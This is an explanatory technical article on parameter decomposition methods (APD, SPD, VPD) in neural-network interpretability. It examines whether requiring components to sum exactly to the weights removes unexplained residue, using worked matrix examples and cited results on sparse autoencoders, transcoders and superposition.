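# Whether exact weight-sum constraints in parameter decomposition eliminate unexplained residue

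## What network decompositions leave unexplained

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, into pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece should do one recognisable job, and only a few should matter on any one input. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internals to work out what algorithm it runs. Older methods in the field leave part of the network's activity unexplained. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights seems to prevent this, but whether it does depends on where one looks for the unexplained part.

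### Weights, activations and two measures of error

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a list of numbers, and after the last layer it gives a probability for each possible next token. The activations, which are the intermediate numbers passed from layer to layer, change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

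Most weights sit in matrices. A weight matrix is a linear map: each entry of its output is a weighted sum of the entries of its input, so doubling the input doubles the output. The matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (1, 1) to (2, 3). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, which for *W* is two. The outer product of two vectors *u* and *v* is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the product of *u*'s *i*-th entry and *v*'s *j*-th. With *u* = (2, 3) and *v* = (1, 0) it has the rows (2, 0) and (3, 0). Whatever the input, this matrix returns some multiple of (2, 3), so its rank is one. Every matrix is a sum of such rank-one pieces, and any matrix of rank two or more is such a sum in endlessly many ways. Between the matrices a network applies nonlinear functions, for example one that sets negative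 numbers to zero. Without them the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map.

Two measures recur in the literature on language models and imitations of them. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model or its imitation predicts text. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the imitation's probabilities differ from the original's, and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the original gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the imitation gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.51 nats. If the first token turns out to be right, the imitation has a lower cross-entropy than the original, although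 it is a poor copy.

### Sparse approximations and their error

Reading activations number by number rarely works, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, and pays for it with small interference between them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to undo this. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set it out, an SAE takes an activation vector *x* and computes a much longer list of non-negative numbers *f*(*x*), almost all of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each non-zero entry. Researchers call these directions latents or features, and label them by looking at the texts on which each one is active. One common training objective is

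$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector, $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ counts the active latents, and λ sets the price of each.

The objective makes a remainder almost inevitable. A latent stays inactive if it would improve the reconstruction by less than the penalty for activating it, and whatever it would have captured remains in the difference $x-\hat{x}$. This vector changes with each input and has no labels because it has no latents of its own.

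The size of the residue is usually reported as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. SAEs can look nearly perfect on this measure. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced much of that to an artefact. In many language models a few activations are enormous, and they line up so closely that a single direction carries between about 70 and 99.9 per cent of all the variance. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost exactly, which accounts for most of its good score. If the direction's share of the variance is $w_1$, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is close to 900.

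Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layer of a range of open models. For five of them they measured:

| Model | Variance unexplained, all directions | Variance unexplained outside the dominant direction | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
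| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The last column gives the damage from replacing a single layer's activations with their reconstructions. The Qwen SAE misses more of the variance (previous column) than the Pythia SAE but does half as much damage, so the size of an error in the activations is a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

These SAEs are small. Delisle and Tan gave them about 2,000 to 33,000 latents and five million tokens of Wikipedia text, whereas the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have 16,000 to a million latents. The error falls slowly as SAEs grow. On GPT-2, doubling the number of latents lowered the error outside the dominant direction from 14.9 to 13.1 per cent, and allowing 128 active latents instead of 64 lowered it to 11.3. Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This lowered Qwen's error from 33 to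 22 per cent but reduced the error in the other models by less than a twentieth. McDougall and colleagues still list how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem.

Transcoders go further and imitate a computation. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between token positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output from a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. With their largest transcoder, which had ten million latents, the resulting "replacement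 model" had the same most likely next token as the original on half the test prompts. They chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives a figure of about 50 per cent for full replacement.

Because a model that disagrees with the original half the time is hard to study, Ameisen and colleagues correct it. For one fixed prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and add, at every layer and position, the exact vector that the transcoder failed to produce. The corrected model matches the original perfectly, but only on that prompt, because the correction for one input is wrong for the next, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. In their diagrams of the computation, the corrections appear as "error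 nodes", which influence other nodes but receive no input themselves, and nobody knows what they represent. On one prompt, a request for malware disguised by scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, reports that removing error nodes from circuits built out of SAE latents severely disrupts the model.

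The match is exact by construction because the error node is defined as whatever was missing. Adding it back makes the total correct without explaining the missing part. One could suspect the same of any method whose parts add up to the whole.

### Why decompose the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) lists reconstruction error among several reasons to stop starting from activations. Another is that SAEs do not settle on one set of units. Larger SAEs trained on the same model yield more and finer features without converging on a true list, as Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* explains. SAEs also leave feature geometry unexplained, meaning why the learned directions lie at the angles they do. Goodfire, an interpretability company where several of the same researchers later worked, compares activations to a program's runtime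 variables and weights to its source code.

Transcoders describe a network's computation, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the functions a transcoder fits differ in form from the network's own, which makes them hard to relate to its weights and nonlinearities. Someone who wanted to change one behaviour by editing the weights would not know which weights to edit. Ameisen and colleagues raise a deeper worry about their own method, that a transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the network's and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

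Braun and colleagues proposed writing all of a network's weights as one long vector and splitting that vector into a sum of *parameter components*. Each component is a vector with one entry for every weight, so it can spread over many neurons and several layers. For example, they contend that in a network that has learned that the sky is blue, a single direction in weight space stores this fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but deleting the direction would not affect the output on other inputs.

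Not every split is worth having. A list of what each neuron does is perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long and its units are jumbled. From the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description that fits the data, Braun and colleagues derived three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the original network.
- Minimality: as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behaviour on its training data, input by input.
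- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

"Faithfulness" has other meanings in this literature, some of which concern behaviour rather than whether components sum to the original weights, so "weight-sum condition" is the safer name. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) has two successors, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Both build components out of rank-one matrices called subcomponents.

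### Three places for a residue

A decomposition's residue is whatever it fails to account for. The small matrix *W* is enough to show that a decomposition can have a residue in one place and none in another.

The most literal kind of residue is the original weight matrix minus the sum of the pieces. If the only piece were the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), the residue would be the 3 in the lower corner. The weight-sum condition is meant to remove this residue, and VPD satisfies it by keeping the difference as an extra component.

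A residue in the output is what goes missing when only the selected components run. Consider two ways of splitting *W* into rank-one pieces:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sums are exact. On the input (1, 0), the correct output is (2, 0). In the left split, the first piece produces this output and the second contributes nothing. In the right split, the first piece produces (2, 3), and the second must add (0, −3) to correct it. An explanation that kept only the first piece of the right split would therefore get the output wrong, even though the split accounts for every weight. In a real network, one measures this gap as KL divergence from the original model or as a rise in cross-entropy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes a related distinction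 for transcoders between *reconstruction*, how closely each transcoder approximates its MLP's output, and *replacement*, how well the assembled model stands in for the original.

The third kind of residue is in the description. The output is right, but nobody has described some of the computation that produces it. If *W* is left whole and called a component, nothing is missing from the weights or the output, but nothing has been explained. Bushnaq and colleagues use this case, the whole model as "one big parameter component", to show why a simplicity requirement is needed. Less extreme versions are harder to spot. A component may combine two unrelated jobs, or the selected components may produce the right output through a computation the network does not use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a decomposition to be faithful to the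 network's mechanisms.

The case for the weight-sum condition rests on a guarantee that Braun and colleagues put in a footnote. Components that sum to the original weights must behave as the original network does, provided that all of them are included. But minimality requires an explanation that includes only a few. This leaves open whether an exact weight sum still ensures a complete output, or a complete account of how the network computed it, once most of the components are switched off.

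## What the weight-sum condition guarantees

APD and SPD meet the weight-sum condition only approximately, through training, whereas VPD meets it exactly, by definition.

### Approximate sums and an exact one

APD applies the condition to whole parameter vectors. With θ\* for the vector of all *N* weights and $P_1,\dots,P_C$ for the components, one term in the training objective of Braun and colleagues is the mean squared error

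$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big\lVert \theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

the average squared gap between a weight and the components' total at that weight. Nothing holds this term at zero. Training adds it to the terms for minimality and simplicity and minimises the whole, so a decomposition can come out ahead by leaving small errors in the sum if they make the active components fewer or simpler.

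Whole parameter vectors are expensive, since a hundred of them take a hundred times as much memory as the network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore split each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. For the matrix numbered *l*,

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^{\top},$$

where each term is the outer product of two learned vectors. The training term is the same mean squared error, now taken over the entries of all the matrices. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. The sum is still approximate. In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues concede that their requirements can trade off against each other, and that in practice they decide how much each one matters and minimise the total.

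VPD replaces the approximation with a definition. For every matrix it decomposes, the VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues defines a Delta component,

$$\Delta^l:=W^l-\sum_{c}u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^{\top},$$

and keeps it alongside the subcomponents. Moving the sum to the other side gives $W^l=\sum_c u_c^l(v_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l$, which is true whatever the vectors are. It would hold if they were random numbers, before any training. It would hold if they were all zero, in which case Delta would be the entire matrix. An exact total is therefore no evidence that the subcomponents are any good.

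Two things are meant to keep Delta from filling up with the network's real work. One is that its causal importance is zero by definition on every input. Causal importance is a number from 0 to 1, and a zero means that removing the component, wholly or in part, should leave the output alone. Training tests this by removing Delta to varying degrees and comparing outputs, which in theory would be enough. In practice the tests are imperfect, and a Delta component can have any rank, so it can hold a more complicated computation than a subcomponent can. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also penalise its size:

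$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Delta-L2}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{i,j}\big)^2 .$$

VPD trains the subcomponents to sum to the weights using the same term as SPD. Unlike SPD, it counts the gap between that sum and the weights as a component of the decomposition, called Delta, which a researcher can switch on and off. In the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, leaving Delta out while keeping every subcomponent raised the cross-entropy loss from 2.71 to 2.72.

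The penalty depends on Delta's size, which is only loosely related to what Delta does. Suppose Delta is a 768 by 768 matrix whose entries have a root-mean-square size of ε. If the entries look like random noise, no input of length 1 produces an output longer than about 55ε. If Delta is instead a rank-one matrix with the same root-mean-square entry size, one particular input of length 1 produces an output of length 768ε. Both Deltas incur the same penalty, but the second could carry out a specific operation on one input direction about fourteen times as strongly as the first could on any.

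The exact sum also covers only the weights that researchers choose to decompose. APD and SPD treat the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result, as one component that is always on. In the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices containing about 28 million weights in total. They did not decompose the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors and holds more than half of the model's parameters.

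### With everything switched on

Within those limits, an exact sum guarantees that the network with every component active is identical to the original, even on inputs not used in the decomposition.

Delta is a fixed matrix, whereas a transcoder needs separate error nodes for every prompt. Delta's contribution changes with the input but always follows the same linear rule, which researchers could at least study. Parameter components also stay within the original network's architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues describe them as "just a different set of coordinates" for the weights, and any combination of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had. A transcoder can compute things that the original network could not, because it is wider and has different nonlinearities.

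The behavioural sense of "faithfulness" comes from earlier research on circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that a researcher proposes is responsible for some task, and it is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on that task. Braun and colleagues call their criterion stricter, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network with one hidden neuron that computes 2·max(0, 3*x*) gives the same output for every *x* as one that computes 3·max(0, 2*x*). Components that add up to the second network's weights reproduce the first network's behaviour exactly but don't add up to its weights.

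The comparison holds for the whole set of components. But a circuit is only a part of the network, tested with the rest switched off, and the weight-sum condition guarantees nothing about parts. When a network has more than one layer, the components' outputs generally don't add up to the network's output, even if their weights add up exactly. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by 2 and then by 2 again, so that it outputs 4*x*. Two identical components, each with a weight of 1 in both layers, sum exactly to these weights. But each component outputs *x* on its own, for a total of 2*x*. The other 2*x* comes from the first layer of each component feeding the second layer of the other, and it disappears when either component is switched off.

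### Many exact sums

Even within a single matrix, where outputs do add up, an exact sum does little to pin down the pieces. The 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is enough to show this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}
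=\frac23\sum_{k=1}^{3}v_kv_k^{\top}.$$

The first split uses the projections onto the two axes, so one piece keeps the first entry of the input and the other keeps the second. The next split uses the projections onto the two diagonals, and rotating the pair by any other angle would also give an exact sum. The last split uses three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, $v_1=(1,0)$, $v_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $v_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The projections onto them sum to one and a half times the identity, which is why they are scaled by two thirds.

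On the input (1, 0), all three splits return (1, 0) when every piece is running. With only the first piece running, the axis split still returns (1, 0), the diagonal split returns (½, ½), and the three-way split returns (⅔, 0). If a network's inputs always lie along an axis, the axis split needs only one piece at a time to describe what the network does, while the diagonal split needs two. For inputs along the diagonals, the reverse is true. Which description is better depends on the inputs the network receives and on what later layers do with the result, so it can't be determined from the matrix alone.

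Larger matrices leave more freedom. The attention matrices in the 67-million-parameter model have 768 rows and 768 columns. An exact sum has to satisfy one equation per entry, or 589,824 equations. A set of 1,000 subcomponents has two vectors of 768 numbers each, or 1,536,000 numbers in total. One number per subcomponent is redundant, since doubling *u* and halving *v* leaves their outer product unchanged. That leaves 1,535,000 free numbers, so a typical exact decomposition can still vary in about 945,000 independent ways without changing the sum. Using fewer subcomponents reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. A matrix of full rank needs at least 768 subcomponents, and with exactly 768 the solution can still vary in about 589,000 independent ways. A Delta component removes that minimum, because Delta makes up the difference however few subcomponents there are.

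Merging two components or cutting one in half does not change the total. Constructing an exact sum also takes only one subtraction. Any matrix *A* of the same shape as *W* can be paired with *W* − *A*, and the two will add up to *W* even if *A* is random noise or the weights of a network trained for some other purpose.

VPD's size penalty discourages the crudest version of this, since a random *A* of any size would leave a large Delta. But a remainder can legitimately be very large. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the components that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask, and assign all other data to one high-rank "catch-all" component. This is a sensible way to save computation, and they don't treat the catch-all as an explanation, but it shows that much of a network can sit in a named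 component.

The weight-sum condition seems to rule out splitting a linear map into ever sparser approximations. One of APD's developers argued this in the discussion under *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the LessWrong post that announced the method, by contrasting APD with transcoders. A transcoder given more and more latents for a plain linear map will keep finding sparser approximations to it, according to the developer. APD should find a single component that contains the whole map, because a larger set of sparser components could not add up to the original weights.

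A transcoder can approximate the identity matrix on the plane with 100 latents, one for each of 100 evenly spaced directions, by activating only the latent nearest the input. If 100 weight components each passed their own direction at full strength, they would sum to 50 times the identity. Dividing each by 50 corrects the sum, but then each component alone returns only 2 per cent of an input along its own direction. The 100 components can therefore add up to the identity, but not while also working one at a time. Ruling out such a decomposition requires both the weight-sum condition and the requirement that few components be active.

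### The lookup table

Putting the two demands together is still not enough. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues construct a decomposition that meets both and is worthless. For every datapoint *x* in the training set they invent a separate low-rank component $\theta_x$, chosen so that a network with only those weights gives the original output on *x*. This component gets a causal importance of 1 on *x* and 0 on every other input. The invented components will not add up to the original weights θ, so a footnote supplies one more:

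$$\theta_{\text{left}}:=\theta-\sum_{x}\theta_x ,$$

with a causal importance of 0 everywhere. The total is now exact, Delta is zero, and the penalty on Delta is zero with it. Each datapoint needs one component, which reproduces the output perfectly.

A small version fits in one line. Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and suppose the training data consist of the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose correct outputs are (2, 0), (2, 3) and (2, −3). Then

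$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the first three pieces has rank one and depends only on the first entry of the input. That entry is always 1, so each piece returns a stored answer, which is correct for its own datapoint. The matrix's actual rule is to double the first entry and triple the second, but the tripling appears only in the leftover piece, which the decomposition marks as irrelevant to every input. For a new input such as (1, 2), none of the three stored answers matches the correct output, (2, 6).

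The lookup table's residue is all in the description, with none in the weights or in the output on the training data. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, they can build the components without looking inside the network, so the components cannot reveal how the network works.

Training would not produce a literal lookup table, because that takes as many components as there are datapoints. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues imagine a version that needs fewer. It uses a set of expert networks, each of which does one of the original network's tasks well but in an unrelated way. A last component, equal to the original weights minus all the experts, makes the components sum to the original weights. This takes only one component per task plus the leftover, and a real decomposition could easily have that many.

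Both papers exclude these cases by requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination, not just all at once. In the small example, leaving the second piece on for the input (1, 0) changes the output from (2, 0) to (4, 3), which reveals the trick. The weight-sum condition does not detect it, because the leftover component makes the total correct.

### Superposition and the size of the sum

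The weight-sum condition might also be too strict, as a reader of the SPD paper suggested in an online discussion, and rule out the correct decomposition. The reader argued that a network in superposition uses the same weights for several computations. If each computation's component includes all the weights it uses, the shared weights are counted more than once, and the correct components should sum to more than the network's weights.

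The example of three vectors at 120 degrees gives the objection some support. If each direction represents a feature, and each feature should have a component that passes it on at full strength, the components sum to one and a half times the matrix. The developers reply that a matrix that applies one linear map to all its inputs has one mechanism, however many features share the space, and that splitting the map by feature would impose a structure that the weights do not have.

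The remaining case is networks that really perform different computations on different features. For these, the reply relies on a construction from *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024), which shows how to compress many small neural networks into one large one. The small networks can perform any computation, provided that they tolerate a little noise and that only a few of them are active on any one input.

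Bushnaq and Mendel give each small network a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. There are more subspaces than would fit at right angles, so they overlap slightly. Each neuron of a small network corresponds to many neurons of the large one, and each of those also serves other small networks. To recover the value of a small network's neuron, the large network averages over all the neurons that stand in for it, so that a few misfires do little harm. Written schematically, a matrix that carries information from the residual stream to the neurons has the form

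$$W=\sum_{t}R_t\,w_t\,E_t^{\top},$$

where $E_t^{\top}$ reads the subspace of small network *t*, $w_t$ is that network's own weight matrix, and $R_t$ spreads the result over its neurons. The matrices that write back to the residual stream are sums of the same kind. The large network's parameter vector is therefore exactly the sum of one vector for each small network.

Contrary to the objection, the construction shows that two circuits can share a weight, with each contributing only part of it. If an entry of the matrix is 5, one circuit may have contributed 2 and the other 3. Sharing does cause interference, because the second circuit's 3 also multiplies the first circuit's activations and adds a small error. Bushnaq and Mendel keep this error below the noise that the small networks can tolerate. In their construction, most of the error comes from overlap between subspaces, and less comes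 from misfiring neurons.

They also find that the number of small networks can grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, far more than the number of neurons would suggest, but cannot exceed the number of weights. Although a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, it cannot carry out more separate operations than it has parameters. Information theory supports this limit, because specifying an operation takes some minimum number of bits, which the weights have to store. The APD developer in the LessWrong discussion concluded from this that one can require a linear sum without losing the ability to describe what the network does.

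That conclusion depends on real networks resembling the construction. Bushnaq and Mendel designed it to be easy to prove things about. They expect that real networks "probably don't work exactly" this way, and they do not know whether real data are sparse in a way that would encourage networks to learn such circuits. Some of the mathematics was also wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) reports that the original version's errors grow too large in networks with several layers, and presents a modified construction that fixes this.

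*Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025) describes a test of the updated framework on a network with weights set by hand to perform many conditional rotations on two-dimensional features. The framework worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, where *T* is the number of circuits, *d* the width of each and *D* the width of the large network. Under that bound, the circuits' combined width, *Td*, can exceed *D* only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as a single circuit. Networks small enough to run on a laptop therefore have little room for superposition.

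The objection therefore fails as a general claim, because superposition does not force components to sum to more than the weights, and in the known constructions they sum exactly. Whether training produces such networks is a separate question. It depends on what Braun and colleagues call the "assumption of parameter linearity", which is that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights and that the ones an input does not use can be removed in any combination. They found that this held approximately in their toy models and regard it as an empirical question for larger networks. An exact sum does not show that the assumption holds, because a leftover component would complete the total even in a network where it is false.

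## How the methods select the components an input uses

An exact sum describes the network with every component switched on. To describe what the network does on one input, a method also needs a rule for choosing the few components that the input uses. APD ranks the components by a gradient estimate and keeps a fixed number. SPD and VPD train a second network to predict which components can be removed.

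### Ranking components by gradient

Braun and colleagues count the components each input uses because their measure of description length depends on that number. Naming one component out of *C* takes log₂ *C* bits, or about 6.6 bits for a hundred components, and a description of one input has to name every component that influences the output. Finding the shortest list exactly would mean running the network with every combination of components removed, which is 2¹⁰⁰ runs for a hundred components, so APD estimates the list instead.

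A training step starts with an ordinary run of the original network on an input *x*. A backward pass then computes the gradient of each output, which is the rate at which that output changes as each weight changes. From these rates APD gives every component an attribution:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{i}\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's *d* outputs and *i* runs over all the weights. The inner sum estimates how much output *o* would change if component *c* were removed. The outer part averages the squares of these estimates over the outputs, so that a decrease counts as much as an equal increase.

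APD then sets $s_c(x)=1$ for the *k* components with the largest attributions and $s_c(x)=0$ for all others. It adds up the selected components and runs the network a second time with only those weights:

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c}s_c(x)\,P_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f(x|\theta^*),\,f(x|\kappa(x))\big),$$

where *D* is a distance between outputs, such as squared error or KL divergence. A second backward pass changes the selected components so as to shrink this distance. That should also raise their attributions on similar inputs, so that each component gradually specialises.

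Some inputs need more components than others, so APD ranks attributions across a batch, the group of inputs it processes together. For the smallest toy model, Braun and colleagues set *k* to 0.211 with batches of 2,048 inputs. APD then keeps the 432 largest attributions in the batch, so one input may get several components while another gets none.

A single matrix is enough to show what this procedure can miss. Split the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) into three rank-one pieces:

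$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{P_2}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{P_3}$$

On the input (1, 0), $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ return (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the outputs of $P_2$ and $P_3$ cancel. The three attributions are 1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. With *k* = 1, APD keeps only $P_1$, gets the correct output (2, 0) and records a minimality loss of zero. Removing either $P_2$ or $P_3$ alone would change the output, so both are active on this input. The loss does not detect this because it compares outputs only with all the unselected pieces off.

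Components can also match the network's final output while computing it differently. For some models, Braun and colleagues therefore train the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations as well. They cannot require a match everywhere, because in superposition unused components add a little noise to the intermediate values, which the next nonlinearity filters out. A correct selection removes this noise, so it should change those values slightly. The researchers regard the right balance as an open problem.

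In an interview with Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, Daniel Filan (2025, *41*) asked why the method minimises the number of components used per input and not the total number. For example, components 1, 3 and 5 might handle one input and components 2, 4 and 6 another, although the network does much the same thing on both. Each input uses three components, and nothing in the top-*k* step obviously favours merging the two sets. Sharkey replied that training should pull both sets towards the mechanisms the network really uses, so that duplicates converge. That reply assumes there is a true decomposition. When asked about this, Sharkey was undecided between that view and the more modest one that a decomposition is the shortest explanation anyone has found.

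### Where top-*k* selection breaks down

Researchers have to choose *k* before training, and the results are very sensitive to it. One of the APD toy models has 100 input features, each present with a probability of 0.01, so an average input has one feature. With *k* = 1, some batches contain more features than the number of components APD can select, and APD gains by having one component do the work of two features. Raising *k* to 1.28 made such batches rare, but in most batches APD could then select more components than there were features. It sometimes spread the computation for a single feature over several components, and on those features the top component alone gave large errors. In a two-layer version of the model, restricting components to rank one in each layer nearly eliminated both problems. In a language model, though, nobody knows beforehand how many mechanisms an average input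 uses. Braun and colleagues also tried penalizing attributions instead of fixing *k*, but this worked less well, and they don't know why.

The ranking can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes and removing a component is a large one. Braun and colleagues give the example of a saturated softmax, the function that attention layers use to turn scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and one component supplies all of the first token's 10-point lead. That token's share is 0.99995. The curve is nearly flat there, with a slope of about 0.000045, so the gradient estimate for removing the component is a change of 0.00045. Actually removing it would cut the share to 0.5, which is about 1,100 times the estimated change.

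In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that when the ranking picks the wrong components, training reinforces the error by shaping those components to perform the computation. The components left out receive no gradient on that input, so nothing corrects the mistake directly. A small change in the attributions can also abruptly swap one component for another, which makes training unstable.

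The other obstacle is memory, because every APD component is as large as the network. A larger network probably also needs more components, so in the worst case the memory grows with the square of the number of weights. For the language model decomposed with VPD, storing the 38,912 subcomponents as full parameter vectors would take about 1.1 trillion numbers. Storing them as pairs of vectors takes about 121 million, roughly four times the 28 million weights they decompose.

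### Predicted importance and random masks

SPD drops both the ranking and *k*. For each subcomponent a small trained network predicts the causal importance *g* on the current input, and SPD uses that number to limit how far it may remove the subcomponent. The mask, the factor by which SPD multiplies the subcomponent, is

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{uniform on}\ [0,1],$$

and the masked matrix is $W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}$. An importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1. An importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1, and an importance of 0.95 allows SPD to remove at most 5 per cent.

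Take the three pieces above on the same input, (1, 0), and suppose the predicted importances are 1, 0.4 and 0. If the random draws are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the masks are

$$m_1=1+0\times0.9=1,\qquad m_2=0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7,\qquad m_3=0+1\times0.3=0.3,$$

and the masked matrix is

$$W'=P_1+0.7\,P_2+0.3\,P_3=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.4&1.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, 0) to (2, 0.4) instead of (2, 0), so the cancellation that top-*k* selection missed now produces an error. Training can remove the error by raising both importances to 1, which keeps $P_2$ and $P_3$ at full strength. Alternatively, it can change the two pieces, for example so that their bottom rows become (0, 1) and (0, 2). All the pieces still sum to the original matrix, but these two no longer affect the output for (1, 0), so both can have an importance of 0 without causing an error, whatever the draws.

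The loss that drives this is the average output error over *S* random draws,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x|W'(r^{(s)})),\,f(x|W)\big).$$

One draw per training step turned out to be enough. Since masking every matrix at once gives a noisy signal, SPD adds a layerwise version that masks one matrix at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x|W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l}(r^{(s)}),\dots,W^L),\,f(x|W)\big).$$

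This still compares the network's final outputs, not those of the masked layer, and needs a separate run for each of the *L* matrices. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues merged the two losses by masking a random subset of the matrices in a single run.

On their own these losses have a useless solution. If every importance is 1, no mask can vary and the output error depends only on how well the subcomponents sum to the weights. SPD therefore charges for importance:

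$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g_c^l(x)|^p,\qquad p>0,$$

and a coefficient, β₃ in the SPD paper, sets how heavily this counts against the output errors. In the three-piece example, the charge is what makes changing the pieces a better solution than locking them.

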